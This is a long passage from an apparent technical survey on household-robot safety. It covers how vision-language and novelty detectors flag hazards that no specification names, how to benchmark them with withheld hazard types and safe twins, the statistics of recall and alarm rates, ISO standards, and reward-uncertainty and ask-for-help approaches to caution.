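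### FORTRESS: reasoning before the alarm

AESOP's engineers chose its recovery areas in advance, so one of them might be on fire by the time the drone needs it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for safe places and possible dangers while everything is still normal. It relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm.

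1. A VLM receives a general description of a safe retreat, such as an empty flat roof, and marks suitable points in the camera image. The robot stores their positions.
2. A language model or VLM receives a description of the surroundings, and sometimes an image, and lists what could go wrong there. The answers are short phrases such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", called failure modes.
3. An embedding model converts each failure mode φ into a vector e_φ. It also converts written descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely.
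4. For each failure mode, FORTRESS measures the distance to every safe description, d(e, e_φ) = 1 − (e · e_φ) / (‖e‖ ‖e_φ‖). It sets a threshold Δ_φ, the largest value for which at least a share 1 − α of the safe descriptions are that far away or farther.
5. After an alarm, the robot describes what lies within a set radius of each location x it might pass through, and computes the embedding e(x). The location is off limits if the following is above zero:

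θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − d(e(x), e_φ)

The planner then looks for the route τ whose worst point is as safe as possible, treating physical collisions as one more failure mode:

min_τ max_φ max_(x in τ) θ_φ(x)

If even the best route has a value above zero, the planner tries another retreat.

Suppose the example home has 100 safe descriptions, α is 5%, and one failure mode is "chemical exposure". The sixth-closest safe description is at a distance of 0.60 from it, so 95 of the 100 are at least that far away and the threshold is 0.60. "A leaking battery pack beside the plates" is at 0.45, which is 0.15 below the threshold, so the arm keeps away from that part of the counter. "A battery charger on a shelf" is at 0.70, above the threshold, so the arm can go near it.

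This check works without anyone having listed batteries as a hazard. Ganai and colleagues argue that dangerous situations vary endlessly but mostly fall under a limited number of broad failure modes. In their tests on drone scenes, accuracy generally rose and then levelled off as the number of modes proposed by language models increased from 1 to 50. But the check doesn't protect against a hazard that falls outside every mode. The robot's description also has to mention the danger. If the object detector reports "battery pack" and omits the leak, the distance may well be above the threshold.

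More modes can also cause more false alarms, because each has its own threshold. With ten modes and α at 5%, from 5% to 50% of the safe descriptions would fall within at least one threshold, depending on how much the modes overlap.

The table shows the balanced accuracy of FORTRESS with about ten failure modes and three embedding models. The first two columns use written scenes, and the last uses data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe but a person on a ladder was not. The bottom row shows o3-mini, a reasoning model that judged each description directly.

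| Method | Boats | Road vehicles | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |

FORTRESS reaches at least 90% in every column, but with a different embedding model each time. A builder who chose Voyage AI for its high score on boats would have got 73% on the real robot. o3-mini was more consistent across the columns. Finding the right embedding model requires labelled examples of danger, which a builder doesn't have for unnamed hazards.

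The clearest advantage of FORTRESS is speed. On the drone, checking locations took about 0.01 seconds and planning a route took 1.3 seconds. Listing the failure modes took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model, but FORTRESS did this before the alarm.

### Asking questions based on the task

*OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent monitor that generates specific questions about the robot's task and keeps asking them as the robot works. It does not use a novelty score.

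A language model first writes general rules from a set of example tasks. Each rule has three parts: when it applies, what counts as a violation, and what would look like a violation but is fine. For example, the rule about dropping things applies while the robot is carrying an object. It is a violation if the object falls before the robot has properly released it, but not if the robot sets it down on the way. For a new task, the system adapts these rules to the instruction and the first camera image, then turns them into multiple-choice questions. The possible answers are "violation", "normal", "not applicable" and "uncertain".

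The questions go to Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers and writes no text. It answers all of them in one call, typically in a third of a second. OLED raises an alarm only after two consecutive signs of a violation, so a single bad reading can't trigger one. It also allows for goals that are unmet only because the robot is still working on them.

The rules and timing logic made a large difference. Used directly, Jev flagged at most 8% of failures in each of four sets of robot tests, while OLED flagged 68–76%. OLED's false-alarm rate was 10% in simulation, but 31–33% in two of the real-robot sets and 60% in the third. On 40 simulated runs, starting from general rules instead of writing questions from the instruction alone cut false alarms from three to one, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

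All of these tests measured task failure. OLED could detect the robot dropping a knife, since that is also a task failure, but questions about loading a dishwasher are unlikely to cover a battery on the counter. Jev's poor results without the rules also suggest that simply asking a small, fast model whether anything is wrong may not work well.

### Can models tell odd from dangerous?

A danger check that runs after a novelty alarm receives almost only odd scenes, so it must not classify a scene as dangerous just because it is odd. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hazard or Anomaly?* with 610 images, each labelled safe, odd, hazardous, or both odd and hazardous. They defined a hazard as something that could realistically cause immediate harm in normal interaction, and an anomaly as something that clearly violates expectations for its setting.

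They gave these definitions to six VLMs and asked for two separate verdicts, one on oddness and one on danger. When the models reasoned step by step, they caught 96–99% of the hazards, but only 60–73% of the images they called hazardous really were. The test used equal numbers of all four kinds of image, so half contained a hazard. The false-alarm rate therefore follows from recall R and precision P:

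false-alarm rate = R × (1 − P) / P

The implied false-alarm rates for the six models are 36–66%. Showing the models four worked examples first (few-shot prompting) gave a better balance between recall and precision. Gemini 3 Flash then had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.82, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

That combination also had the lowest joint error, with 23% of individual verdicts wrong. By the same arithmetic, about 16% of its danger verdicts and 31% of its oddness verdicts were wrong. The labellers also disagreed more about oddness, which may explain part of the higher error rate.

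Indukuri and colleagues conclude that VLMs often classify images as hazardous because they are odd. But they don't report how often the models called odd but harmless images hazardous, so the false alarms behind the 19% figure could be spread evenly between odd and ordinary images or come mostly from odd ones. If every false alarm came from an odd image, the false-alarm rate for odd but harmless images would be about 39%.

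Choi, Lee and Song reported a similar tendency in *Better safe than sorry?* (2025), which they call an overreaction problem. Models asked to label scenes safe or dangerous tended to call harmless ones dangerous. Some models still made this mistake when Indukuri and colleagues tested them on Choi's images. One mistook ketchup on a person for blood. Asking about oddness and danger separately improved accuracy significantly when the prompt had no worked examples. The few-shot prompt, which had been best at spotting hazards in the new images, did poorly on Choi's, so its 19% false-alarm rate may not hold in a real kitchen.

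There are other reasons for caution. An image generator made the new pictures from descriptions of construction sites, disasters, weapons and other scenes, and a few researchers without safety training labelled them. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger ones are now available.

### False alarms from familiar combinations

Things other than oddness can also mislead a danger check. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied false alarms about excavators hitting workers, an ordinary danger on building sites. Zhou edited photographs to make 355 pairs, with the same worker near an excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other. Two small VLMs then judged whether the worker was in danger.

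Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 74% of the distant workers as endangered, and InternVL3.5-8B labeled all of them that way. Even when the worker stood several machine lengths away, Qwen raised a false alarm about two-thirds of the time. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's false-alarm rate fell to 11%. Adding a worker to the scene raised Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker into the danger zone.

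The models' internal features encoded the distance. A simple classifier trained on Qwen's features separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for Qwen's own answers. Feeding this internal signal back into the decision reduced false alarms on the edited images, but the signal was almost useless on ordinary photographs, where its AUROC was 0.52. On those photographs, Qwen flagged 93% of safety violations but cleared only 11% of the scenes that followed the rule.

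A VLM with this weakness might raise an alarm whenever a toddler and a knife appear in the same picture. The safety specification's blade rule handles that case much better, because a depth sensor can measure whether they are more than a metre apart.

### Hazards that the model notices and passes anyway

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, looked at the opposite error. They made 60 pairs of images, each with a request that was safe to carry out in one image and unsafe in the other. The two images differed in one small region, such as the item on a child's saucer, which was a detergent pod in the unsafe version. The researchers also asked directly about the detail, such as whether the item was a detergent pod.

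Three VLMs judged 78 of the 180 unsafe cases to be safe. In 61 of those 78, the model had answered the plain question correctly. Two newer models also answered it correctly in most of their misses, 25 of 32 for one and 22 of 24 for the other. A sharper camera would therefore not have prevented most of these misses.

The researchers traced where the information was lost. In a correct verdict, it passes from the changed part of the image to the text that follows the image, and then to the last position before the answer. In the misses, the first step was weak, and the internal state of the text moved towards "unsafe" only 9–20% as far as in correct verdicts. Strengthening the connection between the text and the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 such misses and raised the number of pairs judged correctly from 66 to 93 out of 180. A builder can do this only if the model's internals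 can be modified.

Models overlook some hazards entirely, especially minor ones. In the lowest-severity household videos that Pu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-VL-30B missed the relevant object 65.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 missed it 48.0% of the time. Their own monitor, HD-Guard, handles perception and reasoning separately and had an omission rate below 0.7% for more serious hazards. The test included no harmless videos, so it is unclear how often HD-Guard would raise false alarms.

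The wording of the question may also matter. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that models rarely recognised a state that was already unsafe, though several warned of possible danger before a large share of the unsafe events. Asking what could go wrong next also gives the robot more time to react. However, a model that warns constantly will also warn before most accidents.

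### The example home with a danger check

A perfect novelty detector gives the family about 10 alarms a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is true. Suppose few-shot Gemini 3 Flash now judges each of them, and its errors have nothing to do with how odd a scene is. It dismisses about 81% of the harmless alarms and keeps 88% of the true ones:

False alarms a day: 10 × 0.19 ≈ 1.9

True alarms a day: 0.01 × 0.88 = 0.0088

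The family gets about 2 alarms a day, and precision rises from 0.1% to about 0.45%, though still only about 1 alarm in 220 is true. Under the earlier rule, which treats a missed hazard as equal to ten hours of the family's time, each alarm would justify a response of up to about 160 seconds. That is ample time for a quick look at a photograph but still too little for a five-minute call.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the danger check. The table applies rates from several of the studies to the same 10 alarms. None of the studies tested a household robot, so the figures are only a plausible range.

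| Danger check | Alarms a day | Share that are true | Share of all hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4 on written aircraft scenes | 1 | 1 in 110 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, few-shot | 2 | 1 in 220 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, step by step | 4 | 1 in 370 | 48% |
| Three VLMs on Dehghan Tarzjani's image pairs | 2 | 1 in 370 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Zhou's edited pairs | 7 | 1 in 880 | 42% |

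The assumption about errors is also doubtful. If all of Gemini's false alarms in Indukuri's test came from odd images, its false-alarm rate would be 39% when used after a novelty detector. The family would then get about 4 alarms a day, and only 1 in 440 would be true.

With the real novelty detector, the few-shot check would cut 14 alarms a day to about 3, with roughly 1 in 340 true.

### What the novelty gate hides

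Even a perfect danger check could catch only half of the hazards in this home, because the novelty detector never flags the other half. A VLM might recognise that the medicine on the coffee table is within the toddler's reach, but the robot doesn't query it because the medicine doesn't trigger the novelty alarm. All of the knowledge about danger is in the VLM, and the novelty score only determines when the robot uses it.

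A builder could instead run the danger check on every episode. The next table compares the options using the few-shot rates, assuming that the check recognises familiar hazards as well as new ones. The last two columns cover two cases, one where the check's false alarms are equally common in new and familiar scenes, and one where they all come from new scenes.

| Arrangement | Hazards caught | Alarms a day, false alarms spread evenly | Alarms a day, all false alarms from new scenes |
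|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect novelty detector alone | 50% | 10 (1 in 1,000 true) | 10 (1 in 1,000 true) |
| Danger check on every episode | 88% | 19 (1 in 1,100 true) | 4 (1 in 220 true) |
| Novelty detector, then danger check | 44% | 2 (1 in 220 true) | 4 (1 in 440 true) |

The novelty gate loses half the hazards wherever the false alarms occur. It removes nine-tenths of the false alarms if they are spread evenly across scenes, but none if they all come from new scenes. So the more a model confuses oddness with danger, the weaker the case for putting a novelty detector in front of it. Zhou's results, however, suggest the gate could help, because a model that reacts to a toddler and a knife in the same room would raise false alarms on ordinary evenings, and the gate would remove most of those. A builder has to measure which kind of mistake the chosen model makes.

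Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. Even a slow model could give one verdict per episode, which is only 100 a day. Checking continuously is harder. When Sun and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-6.1 Sol, the false-alarm rate on one set of real-robot tests fell from 33% to 13%, but a typical answer took 9 seconds instead of a third of a second. Repeated checks within each episode would also raise the number of alarms well above the 19 a day in the table.

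One compromise is to use the gate for sudden changes and to review familiar scenes separately, without time pressure. Suppose the home has 40 familiar scenes and the model always classifies a given scene the same way. If it wrongly flags 19% of them, the family gets a single list with about eight false alarms, compared with about 17 a day if the robot reported them in every familiar episode. The robot would have to repeat the review when the household changes, because a toddler who has learned to climb may be able to reach a shelf that was out of reach in March.

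## Testing a detector against hazards nobody listed

To test whether a detector catches unnamed hazards, a builder needs hazards that the specification doesn't name, but somebody must know about a hazard to include it in a test. The practical solution is to use hazards that other people have recorded, and to hide them from everyone who builds the detector.

### Step 1: Draw hazards from outside sources

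Hospital injury records, housing standards and insurance claims are good sources of test hazards because the people who compiled them weren't thinking about a robot's specification. LBJ-Bench, for example, drew on housing guidance and home-insurance surveys. To create test scenes for HomeSafe-Bench, Pu and colleagues combined records from US emergency departments with a survey of household dangers by the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They adapted the dangers to six parts of the home and wrote a description of each accident. A video generator turned the descriptions into videos, and people discarded any that broke the laws of physics. Other videos came from a household simulator, where the researchers manually steered some of the robots into dangerous actions.

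Only part of this list really comes from outside. A Gemini-based detector will probably recognise dangers that Gemini can list, so the test may overstate how well that detector works. The six parts of the home also leave out the kitchen, where the robot in the example home does much of its work.

A separate test team should compare each outside record with the specification and keep only the hazards that no proposition describes. The team would drop a record of a cut from a knife that the robot carries past someone, because the blade rule covers it. The team would keep a record of a scald from a mug of tea that a toddler pulled off a table. The choice of source also matters. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took its seven hazard categories partly from ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots. A builder who wrote the specification from the same standard would find few hazards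 in those categories that the specification had missed.

### Step 2: Withhold whole hazard types

The test team next sorts the hazards into types, such as burns, poisoning and strangulation, and hides several types completely. The people who choose the detector's features, reference data, threshold or prompts must not know which types are hidden.

Testing whether a detector can flag unlisted hazards requires withholding whole types of hazard from training, not just individual scenes. In *HomeSafeBench*, a different benchmark with almost the same name, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models explore simulated homes and report hazards. The training and test homes had different rooms and objects but contained the same five types of hazard (fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and dangers to children). Fine-tuning raised a small model's average F1, which combines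 precision and recall, from 18.7% to 45.3%, compared with 34.7% for the best commercial model. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to find familiar types of hazard in unfamiliar homes. Researchers could test whether that skill carries over to a new type by training on four types, testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each type.

Testers can't make poisoning a new hazard for a vision-language model whose training data already covers bleach. The test is still useful because it shows whether the system catches a danger that its builders didn't list. The testers should keep their scenes private so that the scenes don't end up in a later model's training data.

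Once the builders see the results, they should add the withheld hazards to the specification. The next version of the detector then needs a new set of withheld hazards for testing, because the specification now names the old ones.

### Step 3: Give every dangerous scene a safe twin

Chen and colleagues pair each dangerous scene with a safe version that has the same room, starting conditions and type of movement, and differs only in the target and the instruction. For example, the robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the dangerous one.

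A test of a novelty detector needs twins in both new and familiar settings, so that it covers all four cases.

| | Hazardous | Safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| New | A leaking battery pack on the counter | An intact battery pack of the same unfamiliar kind |
| Familiar | Medicine on the coffee table, as on most evenings | The same medicine on a high shelf, where it is just as often |

To make the second row familiar to the detector, the test team itself has to record some of the reference data, including evenings with the medicine on the coffee table, and mix those recordings in with the rest without telling the builders.

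Safe twins reveal when a detector raises an alarm at everything. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged tasks from images alone and classified every one as unsafe, so its recall and false-alarm rate were both 100%. A detector that did the same on HomeSafe-Bench would get a perfect detection rate, because every video there is hazardous.

Physical tests need stand-ins for anything that could get hurt. Chen and colleagues used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, and a person supervised every trial with an emergency stop within reach. A novelty detector might react to the mannequin rather than the danger, so the safe version of the test should also include the mannequin.

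The team also has to decide which runs count as hazardous. When Chen and colleagues trained π0 only on safe tasks, it completed the harmful action in 33% of dangerous simulated runs. It reached at least the last moment before harm in 61% of them, but then often fumbled. If the team counted only completed harm, it would wrongly label alarms in many of these near misses as false.

### Step 4: Run silently in real homes

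To measure how often the alarm would sound in ordinary life, the builder fixes the threshold and runs the detector silently in real homes, since staged scenes can't show this. Reviewers should still warn the family if they see a real danger.

The choice of homes affects the count. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that older residents, children, visitors, pets and clutter are the baseline for a home robot, not edge cases. He also asks whose behaviour a safety standard should treat as normal. Builders of novelty detectors face the same question when they choose reference data. A detector fitted to young adults' homes might raise an alarm whenever a grandparent uses a walking frame, so the builder should report the count for each home as well as the average.

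A home trial is a poor way to measure recall. The example home has one unnamed hazard every 50 days, so collecting 59 of them would take about eight years.

### What to report

Builders should report hazard recall for each type, alarms per day, and how much warning the alarm gives before harm.

Averages can hide complete failure on one type of hazard. Chen and colleagues put a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, in front of a robot's controller to block unsafe tasks. The model received both the image and the instruction.

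| Hazard type | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The model had an average recall of 77% but missed every property hazard, a category that includes throwing away a wallet or a ring. Yao and colleagues also found that recall varied widely between hazard types and was especially low for falling objects and dangers to children.

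To measure warning time, Pu and colleagues marked when the robot's action first headed towards danger, when harm became very likely, and when the impact occurred. They set the deadline for a useful alarm 200 milliseconds before the second of these points. Claude Opus 4.1 detected a hazard in 94% of the videos. However, its warning came before the robot had started to do anything dangerous in 67% of all the videos, and between the start of the dangerous action and the deadline in only 15%.

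A deadline of 200 milliseconds is too generous for many robots. The arm in the earlier example needed half a second of warning, and Pu and colleagues' own monitor took 3.1 seconds on average to respond. Builders should work out the deadline from their own robot's detection and stopping times, and record when the alarm sounds.

People also have trouble timing these moments by eye. Pu and colleagues' annotators differed by an average of 1.1 seconds on when the danger began and 1.9 seconds on when the impact happened, so the researchers had the disputed videos labelled again. A simulator can log such events directly from the positions of the gripper and the objects, as Chen and colleagues' does.

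A high AUROC on a novelty benchmark can't replace any of these measures. In the example home, the perfect novelty detector would have an AUROC of 1 but miss half the hazards and raise about 10 alarms a day. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the true alarms come in time.

### How many hazards and how many weeks

A detector with recall r has a probability of rⁿ of catching n independent hazards in a row. At 95% recall, that probability is 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1% for 58 hazards and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8% for 59. A detector with recall of 95% or lower would therefore catch all 59 less than 5% of the time. If a detector does catch all 59, its builder can claim a recall above 95%, at 95% confidence.

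| Recall to demonstrate | Hazards needed with no misses | Hazards needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The builder has to choose the number of hazards before the test, because adding more after a miss until the result looks good enough would make the confidence level wrong. These numbers apply to each type separately, so showing 95% recall for seven types takes 413 hazards.

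The perfect novelty detector in the example home would almost certainly fail this test. It misses half the hazards, so it has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the first five. A failed test still gives a rough estimate of recall. If a detector catches 27 of 59 hazards, its true recall is probably between 34% and 58%.

The calculation for alarms is similar. If alarms come independently at an average of λ a week, the chance of hearing none in t weeks is

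e^(−λt)

If a detector averages one alarm a week, the chance that it raises none in three weeks is e⁻³, or about 5%. Three weeks without an alarm therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it averages fewer than one a week. If it raises one alarm during the trial, the trial has to last nearly five weeks to support the same claim.

The example home's real detector, which raises 14 alarms a day, would fail on the first day. A week of recording would produce about 97 alarms, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 11 to 17 a day if the alarms were independent.

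### Why correlated scenes weaken both results

Suppose the test team films ten hazards from six angles each, producing 60 scenes. If the detector always gives the same answer from every angle, those scenes amount to only ten independent tests. Catching all ten hazards then supports a recall above 74%, rather than the 95% that 60 independent scenes would support.

Most scenes are neither identical nor independent. A standard approximation for the effective number of scenes is

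n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of scenes, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 60 scenes in groups of six and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 17, which supports a recall above 84%.

The HomeSafeBench test set contains 3,000 hazard instances, but Yao and colleagues made them by recombining at most 580 individual hazards, all in four rooms of one simulated home. A result from all 3,000 is therefore much less certain than a result from 3,000 independent instances would be.

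Alarms also come in clusters. Suppose a detector averages one alarm a week, but the alarms come in bursts of five when the family has a party, about every five weeks. The chance of three silent weeks is then e^(−3/5), or 55%, so three silent weeks would be almost no evidence for the builder's claim. The builder would need about 15 silent weeks to support it, and even a trial that long could miss yearly events such as Christmas.

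Trying the detector in 21 homes for one day each also gives three weeks of testing and reduces the influence of any one family. But the result is an average across homes and would depend heavily on which day the builder chose.

### Hazards that no source contains

The sample-size rules are valid only if the test hazards are a random sample of the hazards the claim covers. The rules can't support a claim about types of hazard that had no chance of being in the sample.

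Statistics can help a little with hazard types that a source covers but the team hasn't seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of types that appear exactly once to estimate how often unseen types will turn up. If 1,000 injury records include 20 types that appear only once, about 2% of further records from the same source should describe a type that the first 1,000 don't include.

This method doesn't work for dangers that never get into the records, including any that arise only once homes have robots. A toddler might learn to ride on the robot's base or climb its arm to reach the counter. A specification could now name both of these dangers, since they have been thought of. However many tests on burns and poisonings a detector passes, they don't establish a minimum recall for a kind of danger that nobody has imagined. The best available evidence comes from reports of injuries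 and near misses after the robot's release.

### What safety standards ask

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) deals with this problem directly for cars. Its clause on unknown scenarios requires manufacturers to evaluate the remaining risk from hazardous ones and to produce validation results. The standard covers hazards that come from an inadequate specification as well as from poor performance (ISO, 2022), so it applies to a car that does exactly what its designers specified but is dangerous because they left something out.

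*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, summarises the standard's goal as showing that the car is safe in known scenarios and that unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. The standard also covers the period after release. Its contents, as listed by ISO (2022), include observing vehicles in operation and resolving any problems that turn up. A forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gives long-term vehicle tests and simulations as examples of validation, and has an annex on setting and validating an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

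A novelty detector could contribute to such a safety case by reducing the remaining risk or finding new scenarios during operation. But the manufacturer would still have to show how much risk remained, and a high novelty AUROC doesn't measure that.

Home robots have no equivalent yet. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, was still current in June 2026. The introduction to its 2024 draft revision describes hazards as "well recognized". The draft also bases the required performance of a robot's safety functions on the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it, none of which can be estimated for a hazard that nobody has identified.

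The draft has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions that includes a part on verification and validation, but in Lee's view it sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the way people and robots affect each other. For those hazards, manufacturers have no agreed test that a novelty detector could pass. Neither ISO 13482 nor ISO 21448 appears to accept novelty detection as sufficient evidence of safety.

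## Deciding whether an anomaly score can replace a missing safety rule

A builder who has no rule about batteries could instead write a rule that stops the robot whenever the anomaly score is high, and a shield could enforce that rule without fail. But the rule would protect people only when danger produces a high score. With the example home's real detector, only about 1 stop in 1,500 would come in an episode with an unnamed hazard.

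### A novelty rule in the shield

Let N be "the novelty score is above its threshold" and S be "the arm is braking or stopped". The rule is

G (N → X S)

where → means "if, then" and X means "at the next moment". The shield can always enforce this rule because the arm can always brake. It would even meet the standard of minimal interference in *Follow the STARs*, since it would override the controller only to prevent a violation of the rule. The family would still see the robot stop about 14 times a day.

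The shield guarantees that the arm brakes after every high score, but not that braking prevents burns or poisoning. The blade rule also specifies only a distance and leaves out harm, but its writers can explain why a metre of distance prevents cuts, and engineers can check the explanation. Nobody can give a similar explanation for N, because half the hazards in this home look familiar and stopping the arm doesn't stop a leak.

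A safety rule and its shield provide four things, and the novelty rule does badly on all of them.

| What the robot needs | Blade rule | Novelty rule |
|---|---|---|
| A line between permitted and forbidden actions | Forbids moving a blade near a person and permits everything else | Forbids all movement while the score is high |
| Something to do instead | Any action that keeps the blade a metre away | Stopping, whatever the danger |
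| A fixed meaning | Means the same next year | Changes whenever the builder refits the detector |
| A way to check it against a model | Engineers can model how people and the arm move | Engineers can check the braking, but not whether it prevents harm |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shields is that they need an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. That information is missing for an unnamed hazard. Sinha and colleagues add that engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components, which makes provable guarantees almost impossible.

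An anomaly score alone isn't enough to choose the robot's response. Suppose an intact battery pack, a leaking one and a spilled jar of an unfamiliar jam all score 8. A rule that uses only the score must give all three the same response, but the robot should put the intact pack away, keep clear of the leaking one and report it, and wipe up the jam.

Some guarantees do cover missed danger. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state without a warning to εβ, where ε is the permitted miss rate and β is the share of runs that become unsafe. If the permitted miss rate were 10% and one run in 5,000 became unsafe, the limit would be 1 in 50,000. This limit applies only to kinds of danger already on record.

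Safety engineers use novelty detection more modestly, to warn that a robot may have left its operational design domain, the conditions its engineers planned for. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims hold only within that domain, so the robot's existing rules may not be enough outside it.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

The best argument for caution about unfamiliar things is that the designer may not have considered them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, but never thinks of lava. Her formula therefore gives no sensible value for lava, and the robot may drive straight into it.

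Their proposal is that the robot should treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants. Let φ list the amounts of dirt, grass, lava and so on along a route, and let the reward be w·φ, where w holds a weight for each. Alice wrote the weights w̃, but her true weights w* may differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she probably chose weights that work well in the places she had in mind:

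P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average φ that her written weights produce on her test map, and β now measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward that Alice could have written.

Alice's test map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, whatever she writes. The weight on lava therefore multiplies zero in both the exponential and Z(w), and it drops out. If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, what Alice writes doesn't change its belief about lava, so her silence about lava is no evidence that lava is safe.

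Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the robot in the example home can carry a plate through a leak in four seconds or around it in six, and it loses one point per second. Its designers never tested it with leaks, so it considers three possible weights for touching a leak, all equally likely.

| Route | Weight −10 | Weight 0 | Weight +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
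| Through the leak | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around the leak | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises average reward goes through the leak. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, so it goes around the leak.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested whether a robot would avoid lava in a simulated grid called Lavaland after training on a map without any. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each kind of ground. It did about as well when it had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as target. A household robot would have the same problem if its vision system labelled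 a bottle of bleach as a drink.

This method has an advantage over a novelty score because it compares situations with what the designers had in mind rather than with what the robot has seen. If the designers never considered medicine, the robot would stay cautious about the bottle on the coffee table even after seeing it there every evening for months, provided that some feature registers medicine.

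The same reasoning would make the robot avoid a birthday balloon or a harmless new toy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold". In the table above, a pot of gold would have the same three possible weights as the leak, so the robot would go around it too. The method also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, so it can fail if no such sum captures what people want.

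Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to resolving such cases. A later paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. That is reasonable for lava, since Alice would object as soon as someone mentioned it. But asking about a swollen battery helps only if the person who answers knows that it could catch fire.

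### Respecting precedent and asking for help

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives a more general argument for caution, based on an idealised agent that learns from a mentor and plans for pessimistic possibilities. By making the agent pessimistic enough, its designers can make the chance that it causes an unprecedented event in any chosen class as small as they like. This includes unprecedented disasters, even though nobody has defined "bad" for the agent, and the agent still performs at least as well as its mentor.

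This result nearly proves that novelty can replace a missing rule, but only for unprecedented harm. It doesn't rule out the agent setting medicine on a low table if the mentor has often done so. The paper also gives no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent.

A real robot could ask a person for help when it meets something new. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) recommends this because some mistakes are irreparable, so an agent can't safely learn about them by trial and error. Its agent asks less often as it gains experience, and under standard assumptions it eventually performs nearly as well as the person it asks.

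Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also proved that asking can become rare if the mentor's behavior is regular enough to learn. Even then, the agent approaches only the mentor's level of safety, so a parent who sees nothing wrong with medicine on the coffee table would teach the robot to leave it there.

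### Planning away from unpredictable outcomes

A novelty score is more useful when it is applied to actions as well as scenes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter that replaces actions whose outcomes the robot can't predict.

UNISafe uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a compact state z and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives every state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if something has already gone wrong. The filter then looks ahead. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is

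V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. If the robot's proposed action leads to a value close to zero or below, the filter substitutes a safer one.

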